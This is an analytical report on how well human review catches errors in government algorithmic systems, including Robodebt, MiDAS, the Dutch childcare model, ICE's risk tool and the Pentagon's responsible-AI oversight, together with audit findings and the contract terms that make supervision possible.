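Few recipients had the steady pay that averaging assumes. An analysis of government data for the later Royal Commission found that less than 3% of people on youth payments who had earnings had stable incomes, and the share was about 5% for the main unemployment benefit (The Conversation, *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*).

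Deanna Amato, who brought the test case that ended the practice, received a demand for A$2,754. The agency had sent eight letters to an old address and then took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she went to court, it contacted her former employer and bank, which it had always had the power to do, and found that she had been overpaid A$1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid.

### Fewer staff and a reversed burden of proof

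For years before Robodebt, officials compared tax and benefit records and treated a mismatch as a reason to look at the file. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the new scheme treated the mismatch itself as grounds for a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. Some people had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

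The plan's main purpose was to cut labour costs and recover more money, according to Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2024) in *Robodebt*. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

Early results showed that failing to respond did not mean a recipient owed money. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials could expect to use income averaging to raise debts against most of the others. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

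Some staff saw the errors but could not correct them. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes a whistleblower who said that officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. The minister's office publicly dismissed the whistleblower's claims, but the department later introduced a manual check. The commission took the manual check as tacit confirmation that some of the concerns were valid.

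### Who knew about Robodebt

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, approved further work on that basis. The version of the plan that went to Cabinet weeks later didn't mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed.

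External checks then failed, partly because officials controlled what the checkers saw. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the Department of Social Services first left out the 2014 advice and supplied new advice that supported averaging. It produced the 2014 advice only when pressed, and falsely said that the scheme had since changed. The Ombudsman's report found that the system followed the law, and ministers cited the report for the next two years.

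Tribunal members set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department recalculated those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged data alone could not establish a debt, and in November ministers stopped the practice.

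The Federal Court of Australia and the Royal Commission disagreed about how much ministers and senior officials had known. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy wrote that they should have seen that averaging was unreliable, but he found little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. Two years later the Royal Commission, which had questioned many of them and read their emails, found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. The commission's finding deserves more weight on this point, since the judge was approving a settlement and had not held a full trial.

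The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026 the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report found that the other four, including Morrison, had not acted corruptly. The NACC referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

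### Compensation and discipline

The Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid a further A$112 million in 2022. On 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The first payments were due between October 2026 and March 2027, and people who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028.

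The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported about 125,000 registered claimants, which makes the average payment A$3,800. It also put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Officials had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Individual officials faced much lighter consequences. A public service inquiry found that 12 people had breached the code of conduct 97 times, according to ACOSS, the national body for welfare charities. Two former department heads were responsible for 25 of the breaches, but the commissioner could not sanction them because they had left the service. Four people still in the service received penalties such as fines, demotions and reprimands, SBS reported. The inquiry blamed a chain of individual failures rather than any one person, which is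 close to Thompson's problem of many hands. However, the documents also identify particular people who removed a warning or withheld advice.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", DutchNews.nl (2021) reported. Applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores.

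A civil servant had to review each high-risk application by hand but was not told why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The reviewer could look for mistakes in the form but could not tell whether the family had been selected because of nationality. Finding a mistake did not justify the selection, because many families who were never selected may have made the same mistake.

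The model also learned from experience, which could make a bias grow. Suppose 10% of applications from each of two groups contain an error. If officials check 200 from one group and 50 from the other, they will find about 20 errors in the first and five in the second. A model that learned from those totals, without adjusting for the number of checks, would treat the first group as four times as risky. Amnesty describes a discriminatory loop of this general kind but gives no numbers for it.

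Being selected for investigation could ruin a family because officials suspended benefits during the investigation and, for years, demanded repayment of the whole benefit over small errors such as a missing document. Tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were falsely accused of fraud, and some lost their jobs or homes, according to EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*. The harsh recovery rule came from legislation and from how officials and judges interpreted it, so a fair model would have changed which families were harmed but would not have prevented the harm.

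Parents' lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the authorities had done the parents an "unprecedented injustice", and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month, though Rutte went on to lead the next one. The state promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, and the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data.

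### MiDAS with and without staff

Michigan's unemployment agency was in financial trouble when it bought the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor had criticised it for missing overpayments and failing to collect fraud penalties (University of Michigan, 2024). From October 2013, MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two didn't match. Many former claimants never saw the questionnaire because it went to online accounts they no longer used. The software could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud, and the penalty could be four times the disputed benefit.

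The state later checked these findings, which makes MiDAS a rare source of error rates for cases with and without human involvement. An initial review found that 93% of the automatic fraud findings it examined were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published fuller figures in 2018:

| How the agency decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
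|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

These totals differ from the agency's earlier ones. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) counted just over 20,000 automatic cases and about 28,000 that involved staff. Both sets of figures show that the software performed badly on its own.

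The comparison suggests that staff helped, but not how much. If both groups had started with the same mix of cases, 85 of every 100 accusations would have been false and 15 true. To bring the error rate down to 44% while keeping all 15 true accusations, staff would have had to reject about 73 of the false ones. But the agency did not assign cases at random, and staff may have handled those with stronger evidence. "Some involvement" could also mean reading the whole file or only pressing a key. Nearly half of the accusations involving staff were still wrong, even though an accusation of fraud should require evidence that someone meant to deceive.

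The agency also had a financial reason not to check its fraud decisions closely. Its penalty fund, made up mostly of fines for fraud, grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million by 2016, according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database. The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. It later began refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

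Staff must now review every accusation of fraud. But six years after the automatic decisions stopped, a lawyer for claimants still heard daily from people with similar problems, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). Measuring the new error rate would require another review of the same kind, because the lawyer's account doesn't show what share of accusations are wrong.

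### Immigration detention in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationally in 2013. An officer enters facts about an arrested person, such as criminal history and family ties, and the software scores the risk that the person will abscond or endanger the public. It then recommends what to do, and an officer and a supervisor decide.

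In 2017 ICE changed its risk assessment software so that it could no longer recommend release, Reuters reported the following year. The software could still rate someone as low-risk, but an officer who wanted to release that person had to do so without a supporting recommendation. The tool's formal role and the officers' legal powers stayed the same.

Records that the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained under freedom-of-information law show that from 2013 to June 2017, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people whom the government had rated low-risk. From then until September 2019, it released about 3%.

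These release rates do not show how often officers overrode the software. They also do not show that the edit caused the whole fall, because the Trump administration was pressing for more detention at the same time. The edit probably reflected that policy as much as it enforced it. But it made override rates misleading, because an officer who followed every recommendation before and after 2017 would have had an override rate of zero in both periods while treating low-risk people in opposite ways.

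The civil liberties union and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued. In March 2020 a federal judge ordered ICE's New York office to stop applying what the plaintiffs called a no-release policy. By then, people whom ICE's tool had rated low-risk had spent weeks or months in jail.

### The Home Office's IPIC tool

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases caseworkers should act on and what they should do. The campaign group Privacy International obtained IPIC training manuals through freedom-of-information requests. In November 2024 the Guardian reported, based on these manuals, that officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but can accept one by clicking a button, without giving a reason.

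The report describes the procedure reliably because it draws on the department's own manuals. It does not establish that officials rubber-stamp the recommendations, and the Home Office denied this, saying that a person reviews every one. The Home Office could settle the matter by publishing how often caseworkers reject recommendations and what happens in the cases where they accept them.

Having to explain rejections in writing could still affect decisions. Suppose a caseworker handles 60 recommendations a day and thinks ten are wrong. If each written rejection takes three minutes, the caseworker spends half an hour a day on disagreeing and almost no time on agreeing. Sterz and colleagues warned about this incentive. The Home Office has a sensible reason to want explanations, because they could help it find faults in the tool. It could get the same information more fairly by also asking for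 a one-sentence explanation for a random sample of acceptances.

### Medicare's WISeR trial

In January 2026 Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Private companies use AI to help decide whether treatments such as skin substitutes and some nerve-stimulation implants meet Medicare's coverage rules. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it.

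The software may help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a treatment does not qualify. This reserves scarce clinical time for decisions where a mistake could deny a patient care. However, the companies that hire the clinicians receive a share of the spending they prevent, so a clinician who reverses the software's proposed refusal may reduce the company's income. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality and says it will audit the companies' decisions, which should weaken the incentive to refuse requests but not remove it.

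Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and can appeal if they provide the treatment and Medicare refuses to pay. Appeals don't fully measure accuracy, because some patients will give up or choose another treatment. A better test would be to send a random sample of refusals to clinicians who have no financial stake and have not seen the software's output. The results would also help show whether the trial's own clinicians relied too heavily on the software, the question that the SCHUFA judgment left to national courts.

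### The Avola benefits tool

A Dutch municipality uses Avola to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola is a rule engine, software that applies written legal conditions to the facts of a case. A contractor built it, and legal experts checked its translation of the law. According to the city's public register of algorithms, Avola makes no decisions automatically and the caseworker has the final say.

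de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined that promise with eight people from the city, ombudsman's offices and civil society groups. They also read the city's assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights. Asked about Avola's errors, the city had answered that they happen but are so marginal "that no number can be attached" to them. An agency that hasn't counted the errors cannot know that they are marginal, or how many its caseworkers catch.

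One participant from outside the city suggested that caseworkers might be short of time and might have to justify disagreement to quality-assurance staff. This would resemble the procedure for IPIC, but the researchers did not observe caseworkers at work. They found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment.

Complaints may not reveal a faulty rule either. The city sends each complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case, and de Troya and colleagues think it possible that nobody analyses them together. If Avola misapplied one condition to 200 people, 20 caseworkers might each correct one case after a complaint without noticing that the other 180 people had the same problem. Australia's tribunal decisions were also treated as separate cases, although officials there knew about the pattern.

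### Who decided and who paid

| System | Formal authority | Who set the rule or threshold | How problems surfaced | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Department of Human Services | Its senior officials, with ministers' approval | Recipients, media, tribunals and court cases | Recipients, then taxpayers and a few officials |
| Dutch childcare model | Tax officials | Tax authority | Parents, lawyers, journalists and parliament | Parents, then taxpayers and the cabinet |
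| MiDAS | Unemployment agency | Agency and its contractors | Claimants, auditors and a state review | Claimants, then the state |
| US detention tool | ICE officers and supervisors | ICE | Journalists and a lawsuit | Detained people |
| IPIC | Home Office officials | Home Office | Information requests, with no error rate published | Migrants, if a recommendation is wrong |
| WISeR | Licensed clinicians, for refusals | Medicare for coverage, companies for their software | Resubmissions, appeals and audits are meant to reveal errors | Patients and doctors, if a refusal is wrong |
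| Avola | Caseworkers | Lawmakers, as coded by a contractor | Complaints, with no error rate recorded | Applicants, if a refusal is wrong |

In Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch scandal, the people with the least power to change the system did most to expose it. The agencies recovered money from them or stopped their benefits while the facts were still in dispute. A simple safeguard would be to delay recovery until a person has confirmed the debt from the original evidence. This would have eliminated most of Robodebt's expected savings, but many of those savings came from money that people did not owe.

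### Reviews that stopped a system

Courts have sometimes stopped governments from using a system. In 2020 a Dutch court halted SyRI, which searched government data for signs of welfare fraud, because it violated the European Convention on Human Rights, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024). The American lawsuit K.W. v. Armstrong forced Idaho to disclose a formula that had cut disabled people's support, and a judge held that its use was unconstitutional. Both courts examined the system itself, which a review of one person's claim would not normally do.

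Amsterdam built a machine-learning model called Smart Check to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation, but stopped it before it came into general use. The city hoped the model would treat people more fairly than caseworkers did, which was reasonable because investigators make serious mistakes without any software. The Pulitzer Center describes a Dutch woman whose benefits the welfare office cut after an investigator recorded visits from a male friend. She won the benefits back in court.

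Developers found that an early version of Smart Check wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, and adjusted the training data to correct this. The city tested the model on real applications in a 2023 pilot. A 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported that a new bias appeared in the pilot, this time against Dutch nationals and women, and that the model did no better than caseworkers. The city abandoned the model after the pilot.

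Amsterdam's approach was close to the institutional oversight that Green proposed, with evidence gathered before adoption and elected politicians free to reject the model. The city had spent years on the project and had good reason to want it to succeed. But it had also compared the model with its own caseworkers, so officials could see that they would lose nothing by keeping the old process.

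## What auditors found about oversight bodies

Auditors rarely get evidence like Amsterdam's comparison of Smart Check with the city's caseworkers. They read policies, count staff, interview officials and send questionnaires, which shows whether an agency has the people and procedures good review depends on. They don't usually reopen a file or watch an analyst work, so they can't tell whether any single decision was sound.

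Audits give stronger evidence when they find problems than when they find none, because a filled oversight post doesn't show that anyone is doing the work well. Australia's Ombudsman reported in 2017 that Robodebt followed the law, after officials had controlled what he saw. Auditors can go further by redoing a sample of decisions from the original evidence, as Michigan did with its fraud findings. No auditor appears to have published such a check on military targeting.

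### The Pentagon's six tenets

The Department of Defense (2021) set out its approach to "Responsible AI" in a memo that the deputy secretary signed on 26 May 2021. The memo repeats five ethical principles from 2020, including that personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and adds six tenets for putting the principles into practice.

| Tenet | What the department should do |
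|---|---|
| Governance | Set up oversight and accountability within each service or agency and across the department |
| Warfighter trust | Train users, and test systems with real-time monitoring, confidence measures and user feedback |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Develop tools and policies to manage risk throughout a purchase |
| Requirements validation | Write responsible AI into the requirements a system must meet |
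| Ecosystem | Work with allies, universities and industry |
| Workforce | Recruit, train and keep staff who understand responsible AI |

Alissa Czyz, who directed a later review for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, said in an NPR report republished by KJZZ that the tenets are not a department instruction, but that the department has signalled that its people should implement them. None of the tenets calls for measuring how often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation. The trust tenet's monitoring and confidence measures mostly concern the algorithm, so a project could satisfy all six tenets without knowing how many errors its users miss.

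The programme is also meant to speed adoption. The Pentagon's plan for carrying out the tenets says that responsible AI does this by overcoming hesitancy. That makes sense where people refuse good advice, but some of the staff who prepared the Minab strike already trusted Maven to perform a check that it didn't perform.

The memo gave officials 150 days to finish the plan, which put the deadline in late October 2021. They published it in June 2022, with 64 planned actions.

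### GAO's review of October 2026

The most detailed public review of these safeguards is probably GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. By April 2026, almost four years after the plan came out, 29 of the 64 actions were still incomplete. The count doesn't show whether the unfinished actions were the important ones.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the review, reports that the Pentagon authorised ten positions for its Responsible AI Division in 2023, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the division had filled three. The Pentagon had by then reported 378 AI uses, or 126 for each filled position, although the services and agencies do most of the work on their own projects.

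Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the other posts while their office was restructuring. In August 2025 the deputy secretary had moved the Pentagon's AI office, which includes the division, from his direct supervision to that of the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Supporters said the move would bring research and deployment together. Jack Shanahan, the general who first led Project Maven, thought the military would take it as a sign that AI was not a priority.

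The 2021 memo created a council to coordinate the services and the main Pentagon offices, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reported that officials attributed the gap to other work, including guidance on generative AI. During that time, four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what others did while it was building its own oversight structure. The council now meets again, but GAO warned that it could stop meeting again because it has no charter that sets out responsibilities and how often it must meet.

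GAO also surveyed ten services, agencies and commands about one AI project each, such as automatic target recognition. They answered as follows:

- Six said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they had not.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any.

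Finding risks is part of what the tenets call for, although news reports have tended to treat the six projects with identified risks as the worrying ones. The other four projects may be safe, or their teams may not have looked for risks.

In defence purchasing, requirements are the written list of what a system must do. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives a stronger account of the answers on alignment than NPR does, reporting that in four cases no requirements matched the tenets. If so, a developer could meet every requirement without building in, say, a record of how often users reject a recommendation.

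If nobody tracks a system's outputs once it is in use, reviewers have little chance of learning which of their approvals were wrong.

The survey also found that most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and Czyz pointed out that some projects were at an early stage. Nine of the ten organisations had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their written guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. These figures cover only written guidance, and a body that exists in guidance can still stop meeting, as the council did.

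A new committee would not fix two of the complaints in the survey. The Marine Corps said the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where most targeting takes place. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms used in companies' proprietary models.

The sample of ten projects covered less than 3% of the 378 that the Pentagon had reported, and officials said the true total was probably higher. GAO warned that the sample cannot represent the department. It did not include Central Command, which ran the air campaign against Iran. The organisations answered between June and August 2025, before that war and before Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026. Under that strategy, responsible AI also means using models without vendor policies that limit lawful military uses. The answers can't show whether safeguards have improved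 or weakened since they were collected.

The Pentagon agreed by email to both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. NPR reported that it had done neither by 22 October. GAO set no completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress order the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI staff and responsibilities, which were still open in May 2026.

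Hegseth has argued that the Pentagon's staffing and committee cycles take too long, and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". GAO's findings give little support to the idea that this committee held up useful projects, since the four organisations complained about its absence. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations.

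### The inspector general's 2024 evaluation

The DoD Inspector General (2024) evaluated how the Pentagon's AI office develops strategy and policy, and found that the department had not clearly defined the office's responsibilities. The deputy secretary had set a deadline of 1 June 2022 for a directive defining the office's role, but the directive was still a draft in June 2024. Officials blamed the amount of coordination it needed and a shortage of staff to publish policies.

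The AI office had replaced four older organisations, but more than 60 official documents still listed one of the four as their owner. The draft policies would have cancelled or absorbed only six of these documents. Someone with a question about one of the others could have looked for an office that no longer existed. The AI office and the Pentagon's chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and both worried that their duties overlapped.

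The AI office neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it supplied a finished implementation plan, which was enough for the inspector general to close one of them. It also said the Pentagon fell short on AI because of the department's silos, not because it lacked a traditional plan. The inspector general had no evidence for that explanation and left it out. The Pentagon has since issued the overdue directive, which GAO cited in 2026.

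The evaluation relied on documents and interviews in a few offices. The inspector general had also planned to examine how the AI office buys and develops AI, but dropped this to focus on strategy and policy. The main harm described in the report is that the Pentagon might miss some of AI's benefits. The report does not cover how often users accept a wrong recommendation.

### Cuts to weapons testing

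Testing is one of the few outside checks on weapons whose software recommends targets, because the Pentagon's autonomy directive usually exempts them from senior review. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He expected the cut to save $300 million a year.

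The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The starting figure is lower than 126, presumably because the two count different things. On GAO's figures, the office lost about two thirds of its posts within a month and later regained a quarter of those.

The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for reasons that included finished testing, cancelled programmes and the office judging that some no longer needed oversight. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised post rose from about three before the cuts to nearly four after the partial recovery. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped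 on a support contract.

Weapons bought through a faster route, called the middle tier of acquisition, get even less of this scrutiny. Defense News reported that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, and that its staff feared the services could use the route to avoid some tests.

GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented problems. It did not identify a case of this, and the staff it interviewed had an interest in the size of their office. The review covered weapons in general, not AI. But software that recommends targets needs testers who understand it, and an office that had lost so many specialists seems unlikely to examine it more closely than before.

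GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the Pentagon cut its civilian workforce by about 10% in 2025, more than 78,000 people, without consistently analysing the effects as the law requires.

### Civilian agencies and the April 2026 deadline

US civilian agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the White House budget office's safeguards to their "high-impact" AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had done so. Some had, some had reclassified their tools, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory months late, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

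| Agency | High-impact uses | What its answers or updated inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 1 | All the required practices in place, according to the department |
| NASA | 1 | Monitoring still in development and an independent review unfinished |
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Compliance entries filled in; four other uses retired or moved back to an earlier stage |
| State | 2, after retiring one | No information about an established way to appeal |
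| Homeland Security | More than 50 | A few uses downgraded and one upgraded |

The inventory entries are the agencies' own accounts. An entry that reads "training complete" doesn't show whether a doctor using a Veterans Affairs tool to help review a breast exam would notice the tool's mistakes. An inspector could learn more by picking ten of the department's 90 uses and asking for the test results. Publishing the entries still has some value, because it let reporters compare NASA's statement that its guardrails were in place with an inventory that listed two of them as unfinished. Outsiders can't make that comparison for Maven because it is not in the inventory.

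An agency's own chief AI officer may also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or impede critical operations, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Agencies must report waivers to the budget office and disclose them to the public, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Small, temporary pilots may be exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable.

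A count of waivers would miss tools that leave the high-impact category. Customs and Border Protection, part of Homeland Security, downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and erased the risk information it had published. For a visa-screening database that includes facial recognition, Homeland Security gave the familiar reason that the database's output is not a principal basis for any decision.

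GAO has directly audited AI reporting at one agency, the Small Business Administration. The agency had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021 but published its first AI inventory only in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. So for several years, a loan applicant could not have looked up whether software had flagged the application. An internal list from 2024 had 21 uses, but officials said they had since dropped, paused or never deployed each of them. The agency agreed to write procedures for reporting its AI uses.

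Auditors also lack a clear standard to check agencies against. GAO found that the budget office's guidance did not clearly explain how to evaluate and audit AI systems that process sensitive information (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that agencies' policies did not require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, so agencies may repeat mistakes.

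In the Netherlands, where the childcare benefits scandal brought down a government, the Court of Audit asked central government organisations about their AI in 2024, and 70 of them reported 433 systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. Many of those systems may work well, but an organisation that has never assessed a system's risks can't tell its caseworkers which mistakes to look for.

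## How contracts allocate control over AI systems

An agency can usually inspect purchased software only as far as the vendor has agreed to allow, so the Air Force's complaint to GAO about companies' proprietary models was partly about contracts. In a purchase, an agency can also give up choices that it would never knowingly hand to a company.

### Buying software as a way of making policy

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that an agency makes policy decisions when it buys a machine-learning system, often without noticing. Someone has to decide what the system should optimise and measure, which data it should learn from and which errors matter most, and the vendor does so if the agency doesn't.

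Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. When Eric Loomis challenged his sentence, the courts could not find out how the software used gender. In 2017 the US Solicitor General conceded that using gender in such assessments raised a serious constitutional question, but advised the Supreme Court not to hear the case because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no record that Wisconsin officials had ever discussed the use of gender, and concluded that the officials had left it to the vendor.

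A system's definition of normal behavior can also rest on a wrong assumption. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery shops that served East African Muslims from accepting food stamps, because software had found suspicious patterns in their sales. Customers made large purchases minutes apart, often for round dollar amounts. A reporter found innocent explanations. Women often shopped in groups of two or three, families without transport made large purchases on fewer trips, and customers ordered halal meat by dollar amount instead of by weight. Choosing between one model of fraud for everybody and an approach that allowed for different communities was a policy decision.

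The vendor may also set the threshold at which a tool flags a case. Suppose a fraud tool flags 1,000 claims at its default setting, of which 300 are fraudulent. At a lower threshold it flags 3,000, of which 450 are fraudulent. The lower threshold catches 150 more fraudulent claims but also flags 1,850 more honest people, or about 12 for each extra fraud caught. A minister could defend either setting, but would find it harder to defend not knowing that the vendor had chosen it.

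When a US federal agency makes a rule, it must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and give its reasons. Contracts are exempt from this procedure, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge one. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study in which researchers requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed, and most had no record of what problem the software was meant to solve.

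Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to give public reasons for design choices that involve values or limit officials' later discretion. They also propose shared teams of technical experts, and "contestable" systems that show staff the built-in choices and let them object.

The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. Federal rules on public comment don't cover COMPAS, which was a state purchase, and they exempt military functions, so they wouldn't open Maven to public comment either. Keeping design inside government can also fail. Australian officials chose Robodebt's income averaging themselves and hid the legal advice against it. But the argument is right that the time to ask who sets a threshold is before anyone signs the contract.

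### The terms that make oversight possible

Six kinds of contract term largely determine whether an agency can supervise a system after buying it.

| Term | What the agency can do if it has secured the term |
|---|---|
| Access to logs and data | Reconstruct what a reviewer saw, how long they took and what they changed |
| Testing rights | Run the system on its own cases, including planted errors |
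| Notice of model updates | Retest before staff rely on the new version |
| Liability | Make the vendor fix or pay for failures within its control |
| Ownership of configuration | Change thresholds, rules and screens without the vendor's permission |
| Affordable exit | Refuse bad terms, because it could move to another supplier |

These terms depend on one another. Testing rights, for example, are much less useful without notice of updates. Suppose an agency tests a tool, finds that 1% of its recommendations are wrong, and plans its staffing accordingly. The vendor then releases a version that does better on most customers' work but gets 3% of this agency's cases wrong. If the agency isn't told about the update, its reviewers have no reason to check recommendations more carefully than before.

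Liability for decision support is difficult to allocate because the vendor can say that a person made the decision and that the customer supplied the data. Palantir made the second argument after the Minab strike. Dividing responsibility this way can be fair, since a vendor can't check every record in a military database, but it works only if the customer's staff know that the software doesn't check the records either.

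An agency that can't easily leave a vendor will find it hard to enforce the other terms of its contract. The Army could still walk away when it considered AI targeting software for its planned XM-30 combat vehicle. Officials told GAO that proposals included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused and looked for cheaper arrangements. Refusing would have been much harder if crews had already trained on the software.

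### Current federal terms

M-25-22, the White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on buying AI, covers much of this list for US civilian agencies. Agencies must include terms on the use of government data, intellectual property, privacy and vendor lock-in, and must be able to monitor a system throughout its life. The memorandum also says that agencies doing independent evaluations should use test data that resembles real use as closely as possible and that the vendor can't see. A vendor that could see the data could tune its product to pass the test. According to GAO's summary, the memorandum only encourages testing before the award.

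But other instructions could lead agencies to negotiate less. In March and April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable and to consolidate their purchasing in the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer. Ready-made products and contracts save time, partly because they require less negotiation, but agencies may then not get a right to test what they buy.

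M-25-22 does not cover national security systems. The Pentagon's best-known instruction on AI contracts is Hegseth's demand for any-lawful-use clauses, which was at the centre of the department's dispute with Anthropic. Such a clause removes the vendor's own limits on lawful use, but it does not by itself entitle the government to more information about the model, including notice when it changes.

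### GAO's review of 13 purchases

GAO's April 2026 report is the best public evidence of how these terms work in practice, because its auditors read the contracts. They examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs (VA) and GSA, covering 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. GAO chose the sample for variety, so the sample can't show how common a problem is across government.

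The agencies bought AI in very different ways, and each had a cost:

| Way of buying | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a feature the vendor offers | Quick access to new tools | No AI-specific terms, so costs may rise or accuracy decline |
| Agreements outside normal purchasing rules | Attracts firms that avoid government work | Less transparency and accountability |
| Ordering from an existing contract | Prices and basic terms already settled | Little room to add requirements |
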